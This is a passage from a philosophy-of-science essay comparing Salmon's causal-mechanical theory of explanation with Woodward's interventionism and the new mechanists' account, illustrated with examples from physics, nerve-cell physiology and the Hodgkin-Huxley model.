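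Woodward also borrowed Kitcher's example of Mendel's laws of inheritance, which biologists explain partly by meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The molecular processes underlying meiosis vary between organisms, so anyone who followed them in one species alone would miss the pattern that the laws describe. Similarly, people can remember more items when they group them into chunks, and psychologists explain this by how people store information. They don't describe the neurons, which may carry out the same strategy differently in different people. Woodward added that only research on each case can establish how far such patterns are independent of the underlying details, a point he thought philosophers of psychology notoriously ignored.

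These examples count against the mechanism requirement if the explanations are good as they stand, but not against the causal requirement, since being eaten is a cause of a decline in prey. By 1990 Salmon agreed that explanations of this sort could be good as they stand. His example was the peppered moth near Liverpool. Pale moths were common while the tree bark was light, dark ones replaced them when industrial pollution blackened it, and pale ones began to return as the air became cleaner. One can explain these changes by natural selection and inheritance or, in principle, by following the DNA, the making of proteins, and the birth, reproduction and death of each moth. Salmon regarded both explanations as legitimate and did not think that the second superseded the first.

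Salmon called inheritance and natural selection "coarse-grained mechanisms", so he could say that even the evolutionary explanation involves mechanisms. But this requires much less than tracing continuous processes. Woodward had asked which biological and psychological explanations the causal-mechanical account would rule out, and Salmon's 1990 paper sets no limit on how coarse a mechanism may be. The objection from higher-level explanation therefore succeeds against the strict mechanism requirement. It doesn't refute the looser one, but it's hard to say which explanations the looser one would exclude.

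### Geometry and quantum theory

Woodward's examples from relativity also challenge the causal requirement. If a spaceship travels at 60 per cent of the speed of light to a star six light years away, the journey takes ten years by clocks at rest relative to the earth and the star, but eight by the ship's clock. In special relativity, the time that a steadily moving clock records between two events is √(*t*² − *x*²), with *t* in years and *x* in light years, and here √(10² − 6²) = 8. This formula describes the geometry of spacetime, somewhat as Pythagoras's theorem describes the geometry of a flat page. The clock is a causal process, but Woodward held that the effect is geometrical and doesn't originate in any interaction. He contrasted this with the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's earlier theory, which explained such effects causally, by electromagnetic forces.

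In general relativity, a freely falling body follows a geodesic, the nearest thing to a straight line in curved spacetime. Physicists explain the body's path by the geometry of spacetime, and that geometry by the distribution of mass and energy. According to Woodward, they don't appeal to forces, transfers of momentum or continuous causal processes at either step. He suspected that Salmon would deny that geometry explains the fall, because Salmon had argued in 1977 that ascribing such a geometry to spacetime is a matter of convention.

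In 1997, Salmon instead described a freely falling body as a single causal process without interactions, and said that to explain its motion "it suffices to specify the spacetime metric", the quantity that determines distances and times between neighbouring points. This concedes most of Woodward's point. A body on some other geodesic would be just as much a causal process, so the metric explains most of why the body follows its particular path, even though Salmon describes the body as not interacting with anything.

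A defender of the causal requirement could reply that the earth's mass curves the spacetime around it and so helps cause the fall. This reply doesn't work for the clock on the spaceship, because in special relativity the geometry is the same whatever matter is present. The clock is therefore the stronger case against the causal requirement, provided that geometry explains the eight years and doesn't merely describe them.

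Woodward's example from quantum mechanics was an elementary calculation of the chance that a particle gets through a barrier. In classical physics, a particle with too little energy can't get past a barrier, but in quantum mechanics it sometimes can. An electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt has about one chance in 7,000 of getting through a 2-electronvolt barrier one nanometre thick, and about one in 40 if the barrier is half as thick. Physicists obtain these figures by solving the Schrödinger equation, the theory's basic equation, and they treat the radioactive decay of a nucleus in much the same way. Salmon had acknowledged in his book that they don't trace a continuous path through the barrier. Woodward concluded that, on Salmon's account, quantum mechanics would explain nothing in virtually all its applications, although most physicists and chemists find its explanations satisfactory.

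Salmon suggested in 1984 that later theories, such as quantum electrodynamics, might restore a broadly causal picture. Woodward found this unpersuasive, since physicists using that theory add up contributions from all the possible histories of a particle. Salmon also wanted a mechanism for the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts between distant particles, but a series of theorems, supported by experiments, seems to rule out the kind of common cause he had in mind. Woodward suggested that the demand for such a mechanism might be mistaken, much as it would be a mistake to fault modern chemistry for not supplying the purposes that Aristotle would have asked for.

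Salmon conceded this point too. In his history of the debate, he credited quantum mechanics with more explanatory success than any other theory, including explanations of why atoms are stable and why hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths. In 1990 he said that quantum mechanics explains by unification but not causally, and noted that in 1984 he had given only the negative part of this answer. Railton regarded the passage through the barrier as a mechanism, although it isn't one by Salmon's definitions, but admitted that he had nothing very definite to say about what counts as elucidating a mechanism.

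The quantum objection thus defeats the mechanism requirement as a claim about all of science. Salmon could still uphold it outside quantum mechanics, which he had always treated as a special case. Woodward asked why quantum mechanics should be the only exception. Salmon had already stopped looking for a form of explanation that would be right in every possible world, because he thought that what counts as an explanation depends on what the world is like. Physics, psychology and sociology study very different things, so by the same reasoning they might need different forms of explanation.

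### Unification and derivation

In 1989 Woodward based his standards for explanation largely on unification and derivation, not yet on interventions. He argued that quantum mechanics wouldn't explain anything if it were just a vast list of facts such as the half-lives of various atoms. Physicists explain such facts by deriving them from the Schrödinger equation and showing that the same kind of derivation works for many other systems.

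Woodward also thought that a good explanation makes what it explains seem less arbitrary. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed a model of the atom in which electrons could have only certain energies. He imposed this restriction because it gave the right experimental results. In modern quantum mechanics, the restriction follows from solving the Schrödinger equation with suitable boundary conditions. Woodward thought this a much better explanation, and its advantage does not come from tracing continuous processes.

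Salmon granted that unification matters, but said that it comes from the same mechanisms being at work everywhere. Woodward replied that in many areas of science the search for unity comes first. Particle physicists took the Higgs mechanism seriously because of its role in unifying the fundamental forces, not because they were looking for a mechanism in Salmon's sense.

By 1990 Salmon was treating unification and the uncovering of mechanisms as separate virtues. He described a helium balloon in an aeroplane that accelerates for take-off. Most of the passengers asked about it expected the balloon to drift backwards, but it moved forwards. One explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air, which raises the pressure at the back of the cabin and drives the balloon forwards. Another uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity. The acceleration acts like a gravitational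 pull towards the rear, and since a helium balloon rises against gravity, it moves towards the front. Salmon accepted both, as he did for the baby carriage. But the second doesn't describe the pressures that push the balloon, so by accepting it he gave up the mechanism requirement even for an ordinary object in a cabin full of air.

Unification also has problems as a theory of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Kitcher that derivations of earlier planetary motions from later ones, like the demon's deduction of yesterday's eclipse, seem just as unified as the derivations that explain. Woodward's positive proposals of 1989 don't resolve this problem. But his objections about the gas and predators and prey don't depend on those proposals, because we can see that a trace leaves something out even if we don't hold that all explanation is unification.

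Another note in Woodward's paper comes closer to the view he later developed. Social scientists often use statistical models to work out what affects what, such as whether poverty affects the murder rate. Woodward wrote that causation in the more general of these models seems to be a matter of "counterfactual supporting functional dependence", which means roughly how one quantity would change if another did. He wrote that it seems to have little to do with tracing processes.

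## Woodward's view: to explain is to say what would change the outcome

Eight years later, Woodward (1997) built a theory of explanation on this kind of dependence. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, he held that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if the conditions behind it had been different. He gave the full theory, which philosophers call interventionism, in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*.

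The pool player in the earlier example chalks her cue before every hard shot and never before a soft one, so we can't tell from her record whether chalk or momentum sends the eight ball into the pocket. On Woodward's view, the chalk is irrelevant because changing it without changing anything else that matters would not change where the ball goes. Much of his theory is an attempt to say exactly what it means to change nothing else that matters.

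### What counts as an intervention

Some invented numbers for the barometer and the storm show why this needs care. Suppose that air pressure is low on 20 per cent of days and that the barometer always registers it. Storms follow on 60 per cent of low-pressure days and 5 per cent of the others, so 16 per cent of all days are stormy. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with a probability of 60 per cent. But if someone forces the needle down on days chosen by lot, storms will follow on only 16 per cent of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the two probabilities like this:

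- P(storm | needle low) = 0.60
- P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.16

The "do" means that something outside the system has set the needle. Since setting it makes no difference to storms, the reading doesn't cause them.

Woodward calls the right kind of setting an intervention. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug and Y whether the patient recovers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the 2003 version has four conditions on an intervention I:

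- I alone determines the value of X. In a trial, patients take the drug if and only if the researchers assign it to them, whatever they would have chosen for themselves.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. This fails if receiving a pill cheers patients up enough to speed their recovery, which is why the other group gets a placebo.
- I does not itself have a cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. This fails if doctors give the drug to patients who already look stronger.
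- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y. This fails if the nurses also feed the treated patients better.

The 1997 version also required that I not be correlated with other causes of Y, even by chance. For example, a fair coin might happen to put most of the younger patients in the treated group. Woodward thought such a correlation need not have a causal explanation, so he rejected Reichenbach's principle that every correlation has one.

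X is then a cause of Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or its probability. These conditions don't require a human agent, so a natural event can be an intervention if it has the right causal history. Earlier theories, unlike Woodward's, defined causes as means by which a human agent could bring something about, and so had trouble with causes that people can't control, such as earthquakes and volcanoes.

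The intervention needn't be physically possible. Any body massive enough to drag the moon into a new orbit might also pull on the sea directly, which would violate the second condition. But we can still use Newton's theory to calculate what would happen to the tides if only the moon's distance changed. At half the distance, the tidal forces would be about eight times as strong.

### The form of an explanation

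As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a causal explanation of why a quantity E has the value *e* has three parts:

- a true generalisation, E = *f*(C), that correctly describes how E would change under at least some interventions on C
- initial conditions, C = *c*, from which one can derive E = *e* using the generalisation
- information, derived from the same generalisation, about how E would differ if C had other values.

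The first two parts look much like Hempel's model. The third lets us answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", or what-if questions for short. It also blocks the backward flagpole argument, because cutting two metres off the pole changes the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving the lamp that casts it doesn't change the pole's height.

Woodward's main example in 1997 was the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Physicists treat each short piece of the wire as a point charge d*q*. By Coulomb's law, a piece at distance *s* contributes a field of d*q*/(4πε₀*s*²), where ε₀ is a constant. They add up the contributions to get a total field of λ/(2πε₀*r*), where λ is the charge per metre and *r* is the distance from the wire. With a billionth of a coulomb on each metre, the field ten centimetres away is about 180 volts per metre.

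Hempel would have stressed that the derivation shows this value was to be expected, while Woodward stressed that the same reasoning gives the field in other cases. The field would be twice as strong with twice the charge, and half as strong at twice the distance. One can also repeat the calculation for a wire bent into a circle, or for a charged sphere, where the field outside falls in inverse proportion to the square of the distance. It makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. On Woodward's view, the derivation explains the field because it shows what the field depends on and what it doesn't.

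Woodward held that being able to answer a range of what-if questions is both necessary and sufficient for explanation. It follows that an explanation doesn't need a law of nature. Suppose a plant's height depends on the water and fertiliser it gets according to the formula *Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*, where *U* stands for everything unmeasured. We wouldn't call this a law, because it fails if you drown the plant or heat it to 1,000 °C. But if it correctly describes what moderate changes in watering would do, we can still use it to explain the plant's height.

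### Invariance and depth

A generalisation is invariant to the extent that it keeps holding when interventions change its variables. Hooke's law for a spring is *F* = −*kX*, where *X* is how far the spring is stretched, *F* is the force with which it pulls back, and *k* measures its stiffness. If a spring pulls back with 5 newtons at 5 centimetres, it will pull back with 10 newtons at 10 centimetres. But a spring breaks if it is stretched far enough, so the law is invariant under a fairly narrow range of interventions. Newton's law of gravitation holds under a much wider range of changes in masses and distances, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

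Invariance comes in degrees, but a generalisation needs some of it to explain anything. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, and may stay true in any weather, but putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. The generalisation fails under the interventions that would test it, so it explains nothing. Hempel's model needed a sharp line between laws and accidents, whereas Woodward requires only invariance under some interventions and treats the difference between Hooke's law and Newton's as one of degree.

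Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, used invariance to say what makes one explanation deeper than another. By Galileo's law of free fall, *h* = 4.9*t*², a stone dropped from 19.6 metres lands after two seconds, ignoring air resistance. Newton's laws give *h* = ½(*GM*/*R*²)*t*², where *M* and *R* are the mass and radius of the earth and *G* is a constant. The two agree for a short drop near the ground. But Newton's laws also imply that the stone would take about 1.4 seconds if the earth had twice the mass and the same radius, and about 4.9 seconds on the moon. They include as variables the mass and radius that Galileo's law treats as fixed, so they also show what the truth of Galileo's law depends on.

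By the same standard, the van der Waals equation explains the behaviour of a gas more deeply than the ideal gas law. It accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and it holds over a wider range of interventions. So an explanation can become deeper without following any individual molecule.

Hitchcock and Woodward argue that applying to more things, which they call scope, does not by itself make a generalisation deeper, so the wider scope of Newton's laws is not what makes them deeper. If we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law, by which the pressure of a gas at constant temperature varies inversely with its volume, the combined statement covers both falling stones and gases. But it explains why a stone took two seconds to fall no better than Galileo's law alone. Likewise, one kind of neural circuit might occur in animals from snails to humans and another only in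 a single species of snail. Generalisations about the two circuits explain equally well if they hold under the same interventions.

This breaks with unification, which Woodward had largely relied on in 1989. Kitcher denied that Jones's pills explain why he isn't pregnant, because a rival explanation unifies more. Hitchcock and Woodward object that if an explanation is worthless whenever a rival unifies more, then Galileo's law explains nothing, because Newton's laws unify more. If the explanation is only shallower, then the pills do explain why Jones isn't pregnant.

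The change also weakens one of Woodward's arguments against Salmon. He had complained that anyone who followed the molecular details of inheritance in one species would miss a pattern that holds in many. On the new account, the explanation for one species is no better because the pattern holds in others. His complaint about the gas still holds, because the molecules in the same sample could have followed other trajectories that led to the same pressure.

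### Salmon and Woodward on the same cases

The accounts disagree sharply about omissions and double prevention. In an omission, something fails to happen, as when a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies. In double prevention, one event prevents another that would have prevented the outcome. Suppose a burglar's accomplice locks a night watchman in a cupboard, and the burglar empties the safe. The watchman would have stopped the theft if he had been free, but no energy or momentum passes from the cupboard to the safe.

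The table applies Salmon's strict requirement that an explanation trace continuous processes and interactions. It includes statistical relevance, which he added in 1997, where that changes the verdict.

| Case | Salmon | Woodward |
|---|---|---|
| Chalk and momentum | Processes alone leave both in, since the ball carries both. Statistical relevance removes the chalk if the record includes hard shots with a clean cue. | Momentum explains and chalk doesn't. Changing only the chalk leaves the eight ball's path as it was. |
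| Jones's birth control pills | Processes alone leave the pills in, since he really digests them. Statistical relevance removes them. | No explanation. He would not get pregnant with or without them. |
| Ideal gas law | No explanation by itself, because it traces no continuous process. | A causal explanation. Changing the volume at a fixed temperature changes the pressure. |
| Newtonian gravity | No explanation if gravity acts at a distance, because nothing continuous connects the moon to the sea. | A causal explanation. Changing the moon's distance would change the tides. |
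| Omission | Not a cause. No process runs from the missing water to the dead plant. | A cause. If the gardener had watered the plant, it would have lived. |
| Double prevention | Not a cause. No process runs from the cupboard to the safe. | A cause. If the accomplice had left the door unlocked, the theft would have failed. |

One problem with Woodward's verdict on omissions is that it also makes the neighbours' failure to water the plant a cause of its death, since the plant would have lived if they had watered it. One can reply that people single out the gardener because watering was the gardener's job. But then the gardener's omission stands out partly because of a human expectation, and Salmon wanted causes to be independent of such expectations.

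Double prevention counts against Salmon's account. In many guns, pulling the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring, and the energy that drives the hammer comes from the spring, not the finger. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a protein keeps the genes for digesting lactose switched off until a substance made from lactose disables the protein. Biologists treat the lactose as a cause of the genes switching on, and an account that denies this will fit badly with much of biology.

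The gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, but it doesn't by itself show which of them responds to which. Heating a gas raises its pressure if the gas is in a rigid tank, but raises its volume if the gas is under a freely moving piston with a fixed load. Once one describes the set-up, the law meets all of Woodward's conditions, so he counts it as a causal explanation. Salmon in 1984 would not have counted it as an explanation at all unless someone supplied the molecular account behind it.

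Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas without tracing molecules. This is an argument against the mechanism requirement, but not by itself against the causal requirement. Refuting the causal requirement would take an explanation whose explanans isn't a cause even by Woodward's undemanding test. In 1997 Woodward assumed that all explanation is causal in a broad sense, but by 2003 he and Hitchcock allowed that some what-if questions may have non-causal answers.

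### Circularity and the grounds of counterfactuals

The definition of an intervention uses causal words. For example, an intervention on X must *cause* the change in X and must not *affect* Y except through X. If Woodward then defines causes in terms of interventions, his account seems circular.

Woodward accepts that he can't reduce causation to something non-causal, but denies that this makes his account viciously circular. To find out whether a drug cures people, researchers have to know how patients came to take it and whether other causes of recovery differ between the groups, but they don't have to know already whether the drug works. As in any experiment, they use some causal knowledge to gain more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the account can't be empty, since it conflicts with process theories in cases involving omissions and gravity.

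This is a good defence of the account as a guide to finding causes, but it doesn't answer Hume's question of what the connection between cause and effect is. Salmon tried to answer that question, though his answer may also have been circular, given the problem with closed systems.

A related complaint is that Woodward doesn't say what makes his counterfactuals true. Suppose the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it. Some metaphysicians want to know which feature of the world makes this so, and suggest laws of nature or the powers of things. Woodward replies that an ordinary scientific explanation is enough. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explains why a bottle would fall if I let go of it, and no metaphysical explanation is needed in addition.

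The reply works only when a deeper theory is available, so it fails for the most fundamental theory. The account has a further problem at that level, because an intervention comes from outside the system and nothing is outside the universe as a whole. Pearl concluded that in a model of the whole universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Some philosophers of physics welcome this, because they doubt that fundamental physics is causal. The problem doesn't arise for a gas, a plant or an economy, since each has surroundings from which something could intervene.

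### Do finer details always explain more?

Franklin-Hall (2014) objected, in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, that if depth depends on how many what-if questions one can answer, more detail would always seem to be better. One can explain a car's acceleration by the driver's foot on the pedal, or by a full description of the engine. With the full description, one can answer every question that the pedal explanation allows one to answer, and can also say what would happen if the link between pedal and speed broke down. By this standard, Franklin-Hall wrote, high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished". This conflicts with Woodward's earlier claim that some high-level explanations are better than low-level ones.

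Woodward had defended that claim with a requirement he called proportionality, under which a good explanation cites a cause that is just specific enough for its effect. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too.

Franklin-Hall replied that this depends on the alternative one has in mind. If the target is either scarlet or blue-green, the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at blue-green, so cause and effect match perfectly and proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red". One could also require the explanation to cover every way the pigeon might come to peck. "Red" would then be better than "scarlet", but a long disjunction would be better still: "a red target, or food, or a tickle under the chin, or electrical stimulation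 of the brain". No scientist would offer that as an explanation, and it hardly tells us why the pigeon pecked this time.

Preferring relationships that still hold when background conditions change doesn't help either, because one can write those conditions into the monstrous variable. Franklin-Hall traced the whole problem to Woodward's willingness to count anything that can take two values as a variable.

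Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, agreed that his earlier definition of proportionality was inadequate. He objected to the monstrous variable, which merges the colour of the target with tickling the pigeon, because one can change either without the other. A blindfold would stop the pigeon responding to red but not to tickling. Colour and tickling are therefore separate variables, and someone who merges them can no longer answer what-if questions about changing only one.

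Woodward first replied to the charge that low-level explanations are always better by saying that one has to actually produce an explanation, not merely know that one exists in principle. The movements of the stock market may follow from fundamental physics, but saying so does not explain a crash. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand why some materials become superconducting, though he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons in them. A defender of the ontic conception can object here, as with the gas, that the facts explain whether or not anyone has worked out the explanation. Woodward compares explanation to mathematics, where there is an objective difference between claiming that a proof exists and giving one.

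His second reply, which he calls conditional irrelevance, doesn't depend on human limits. Let E be what we want to explain, X a set of coarse variables and Y a much larger set of fine ones. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

- some interventions on X change E, and some interventions on Y change E
- once interventions have fixed X, no further intervention on Y that is compatible with those values changes E.

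For a gas, X might be the temperature, volume and amount, Y the positions and velocities of all the molecules, and E the pressure. Changing the velocities can change the pressure, as heating does. But once the temperature, volume and amount are fixed, almost any rearrangement of the molecules leaves the pressure the same. An explanation that cites only X therefore omits almost nothing on which the pressure still depends. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observed that without such a separation of scales, we would have to model the quarks to model a bulldozer.

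This is more demanding than the familiar point that different arrangements of molecules can produce the same pressure. It requires that all or nearly all of the arrangements compatible with a given temperature, volume and amount of gas produce that pressure, and only investigation can show whether they do. Whether molecular details are irrelevant also depends on what is being explained. Details that are irrelevant to the pressure matter a great deal in explaining why one smoke particle moved to the left.

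Woodward claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than a complete microscopic one would be if we could produce it. He also admits that conditional irrelevance is often only approximate. For example, facts about neurons probably make a difference to much of human behaviour even given all the psychological facts, and in that case an explanation that includes both is better.

That answers the charge of uniform impoverishment, because it shows that extra detail sometimes adds nothing relevant to the question. It does not show that high-level explanations can be superior in principle. The result is compatible with the earlier objection to Salmon about the gas. That objection concerned only a record of the molecules' actual paths, whereas Franklin-Hall's rival is a complete microscopic theory, from which one could in principle work out the other possible paths as well.

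### How the influence gets from cause to effect

A defender of Salmon can accept nearly all of this and still object that Woodward doesn't require an explanation to include how the drug, once swallowed, brings about the recovery. On Woodward's account, we can explain the recovery by showing that the patient would not have recovered without the drug, and perhaps how recovery would vary with the dose. Salmon's processes were supposed to supply the missing information about how the drug works.

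Hitchcock and Woodward do not object to adding the intermediate steps between cause and effect. One can explain a plant's height by the water it received, and then explain how the water affected certain growth processes and how these affected the height. Each step has its own generalisation, invariant under its own range of interventions, and more steps make the explanation richer. On their view, though, the shorter explanation is already causal without the added steps.

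Salmon's defender can reply that however many steps we insert, we learn from each only that one thing would change if another did. We can still ask how the influence gets from any step to the next. In Salmon's theory this question has a final answer, because a process carries its influence simply by having the mark or the conserved quantity at every point along the way.

Following a conserved quantity does seem to add something to the explanation of a billiard ball's motion. It's harder to see what it adds in medicine. Pharmacologists usually explain how a drug works by listing intermediate steps, such as the receptor it binds to and the reaction it blocks, and they establish each step by interfering with it. They rarely follow a conserved quantity from the tablet to the recovery. When a drug works by blocking something harmful, there may be no such path to follow, but the explanation by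 steps is still a good one.

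## The new mechanists' view: to explain is to show how organised parts produce the behaviour

When pharmacologists explain a drug's effect by the receptor it binds to and the reaction it blocks, they describe parts of the body and what those parts do to one another. In the 1990s several philosophers, now called the new mechanists, began to build a theory of explanation on such descriptions. Most of them wrote about biology and neuroscience, and one, Carl Craver, had been Salmon's student. They agreed with Salmon that to explain something is to find its place among causes, but Salmon had never developed an account of constitutive explanation, which explains a whole's behaviour by its parts. Siegel and Craver point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that his definitions made such an account hard to give. He defined a causal interaction as one in which two processes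 meet, exchange something and carry it away. A whole never meets its parts, because it is always where they are, and it can't get from them any charge or momentum that it didn't already have.

### From processes to systems

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists analyse a complex system by breaking its behaviour down into simpler operations and looking for the part that performs each one. Sometimes scientists have to give up the search for separate parts, because an operation involves the whole system.

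According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), Stuart Glennan arguably gave the first definition of a mechanism in this sense. In 1996 he described it as a complex system that produces a behaviour by the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver gave the best-known definition in 2000, describing mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are things such as proteins, and activities are what they do, such as binding or opening.

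Glennan argued in 2002 that the defects of Salmon's account came from an inadequate analysis of mechanisms. A mechanism in Glennan's sense is a system, like a clock or a cell, that behaves in much the same way again and again, whereas a process in Salmon's sense happens only once. Glennan now replaced "causal laws" with generalisations that stay invariant when something changes, a notion he took from Woodward.

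The new definition helps with two objections to Salmon. If we treat the cue ball and the eight ball as parts of a system, the generalisation that connects them relates their momenta and does not involve chalk. Woodward had also objected that a trace of every molecule in a gas covers only one sample. A description of a system covers many possible inputs, and the system's parts can be any size, so two populations of animals can be the parts of a mechanism.

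But Woodward's invariance is what excludes the chalk, and it could do so without any mention of mechanisms. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) describes how the project changed direction. Salmon had used mechanisms to say what causation is, whereas the new mechanisms are "glued together by causes", so anyone who appeals to them needs a separate theory of causation.

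### How a nerve cell fires

An action potential, or nerve impulse, is a brief swing in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane that travels along the cell's long fibre, the axon. Physiologists worked out how it happens in the squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre thick. At rest, the inside of this axon is about 65 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Sodium ions are about nine times as concentrated outside as inside, and potassium ions about twenty times as concentrated inside as outside.

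Both ions are positively charged. Each tends to diffuse to the side where it is scarcer, but a voltage across the membrane can hold it back. At room temperature, the voltage that exactly balances diffusion is 58 × log₁₀(concentration outside ÷ concentration inside) millivolts. This comes to about +55 for sodium and −75 for potassium. The membrane's voltage moves towards the balancing value of whichever ion can cross more easily, and an impulse happens like this:

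1. A stimulus makes the inside of the axon 10 to 20 millivolts less negative.
2. Sodium channels, which are proteins that form pores in the membrane, open in response. Sodium flows in and makes the inside still less negative, which opens more channels. The voltage shoots past zero towards +55.
3. Within about a millisecond the sodium channels shut themselves off. Potassium channels, which respond more slowly, have opened by now, and potassium flows out.
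4. The voltage falls towards −75, slightly below its resting level, and the potassium channels close.
5. Meanwhile, current from the active patch of membrane has raised the voltage in the patches on either side. The patch ahead fires next. The patch behind can't, because its sodium channels haven't recovered yet, so the impulse keeps moving in one direction.

New mechanists stress that an explanation of the nerve impulse has to include how the axon's parts are organised in space and time, as well as what they are. If the potassium channels opened as quickly as the sodium channels, the two currents would largely cancel and there would be no sharp impulse, even though the axon would have the same parts.

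Salmon could have followed the ions, since they carry charge, a conserved quantity. But the voltage stops rising partly because sodium stops coming in, and no process connects the ions that stay outside to the voltage. Craver and Glennan avoid this problem by adopting Woodward's account of causation. On his account, the closing of the channels is a cause because the voltage would have stayed high for longer if they had remained open.

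### What belongs to the mechanism

An axon contains a great deal besides channels and ions, so mechanists need a way to tell working parts from the rest. Craver's test, which he published in 2007 and called mutual manipulability, has three conditions. Suppose X is a candidate part and S is the whole system. X's activity belongs to the mechanism for S's behaviour if:

- X is part of S
- some intervention on X's activity changes S's behaviour
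- some intervention on S's behaviour changes X's activity.

The sodium channels meet the conditions, because tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops the impulse by blocking them, and making the axon fire opens them. Most of the axon's contents do not. In the early 1960s Hodgkin, Baker and Shaw squeezed the contents out of squid axons and refilled the axons with a salt solution, and they still fired. The third condition excludes things that merely keep the system going. For example, stopping a person's heart ends their mental arithmetic, but doing mental arithmetic has little effect on the heart.

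Which parts belong to a mechanism depends on which behaviour one wants to explain. A pump in the axon's membrane maintains the differences in ion concentration by pushing sodium out and drawing potassium in. If a poison stops the pump, a giant axon can still fire thousands of times. The pump is therefore part of the mechanism by which the axon can keep firing for days, but not of the mechanism for a single impulse.

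In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter object that Craver's third condition makes no sense on Woodward's definition of an intervention. A mimosa leaf folds when someone touches it because cells at its base release potassium ions, lose water pressure and collapse. To show that the release belongs to the mechanism, one has to change it by intervening on the folding. But the release is the first stage of the folding, so the folding can't cause it. A touch must therefore affect the ions by a route that doesn't go through the folding, which Woodward's definition forbids.

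If that is right, either nothing passes Craver's test, or wholes do cause changes in their own parts. Bert Leuridan accepts that parts and wholes cause each other. Most mechanists don't, because they think a cause should be distinct from its effect and come before it. Baumgartner and Gebharter consider loosening Woodward's definition to allow for parts and wholes, but argue that passing the test would then no longer be evidence that something is a component. They propose also looking for "fat-handed" interventions, which change several things at once. If interventions on the folding always change some of the cells' activities too, the best explanation is that those activities make up the folding.

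Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that Craver's test was about evidence, not about what makes something a component. They also redescribe the experiments so that nobody has to intervene on a whole. For example, a roundworm backs up when touched on the head. In one experiment, the researcher touches the worm and checks whether a certain neuron responds. In another, the researcher changes the neuron's activity directly and checks whether the worm backs up. Both experiments test ordinary causal claims. On their view, a component is whatever lies causally between the input and the output, which here are the touch and the retreat.

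This removes the confusion about intervening on wholes. It also makes constitutive explanation fit the causal requirement more easily, because intermediate causes alone can explain how a touch leads to a retreat. But Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, contend that it introduces new confusions and doesn't achieve what the original test was for. If they are also right that constitution is a separate, non-causal relation, even the new mechanists' favourite explanations depend partly on something other than causes.

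### The Hodgkin-Huxley model and the dispute over detail

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the squid's action potential, before anyone had identified an ion channel. They had found a way to hold the voltage across a patch of membrane fixed while they measured the current through it. Their central equation adds up the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak:

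*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *g*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

Here *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *V*ₖ and *V*ₙₐ are the voltages at which potassium and sodium have no net flow across it. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for one of the currents, where conductance measures how easily the current flows. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and rise or fall at rates that depend on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley chose those rates to fit their measurements. They then calculated the shape and speed of an impulse. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real axon.

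Hodgkin and Huxley had a physical picture in mind for *n*⁴. If potassium can cross the membrane only where four independent particles are all in position, and each is in position with probability *n*, the path is open with probability *n*⁴. But they warned that quite different equations might have fitted the data equally well, so the model's success was no evidence for the particles.

Craver concluded that the Hodgkin-Huxley model was only a mechanism sketch. Darden had distinguished sketches, which have gaps that scientists can't fill yet, from schemas, which are abstract descriptions that they know how to fill in, such as "DNA → RNA → protein". The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes how the conductances change with voltage but not what in the membrane changes them. Craver and David Kaplan later proposed that a model in neuroscience explains a behaviour only if at least some of its variables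 correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the real mechanism.

In 2014 Arnon Levy argued that Hodgkin and Huxley had left molecular detail out of their model on purpose. According to Levy, the model explains the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of many small events in the membrane, and it can do this without describing what each event involves. Mazviita Chirimuuta went further and attributed to Craver and Kaplan the principle "the more details the better". Chirimuuta's counterexamples include a computation in which a circuit scales down each neuron's response according to the activity of its neighbours. Many different mechanisms can carry out this computation. According to Chirimuuta, neuroscientists explain why circuits perform it by showing that it encodes information efficiently, which they can do without breaking any circuit down into its parts. Other critics appeal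 to minimal models, which leave out almost everything about a system's parts.

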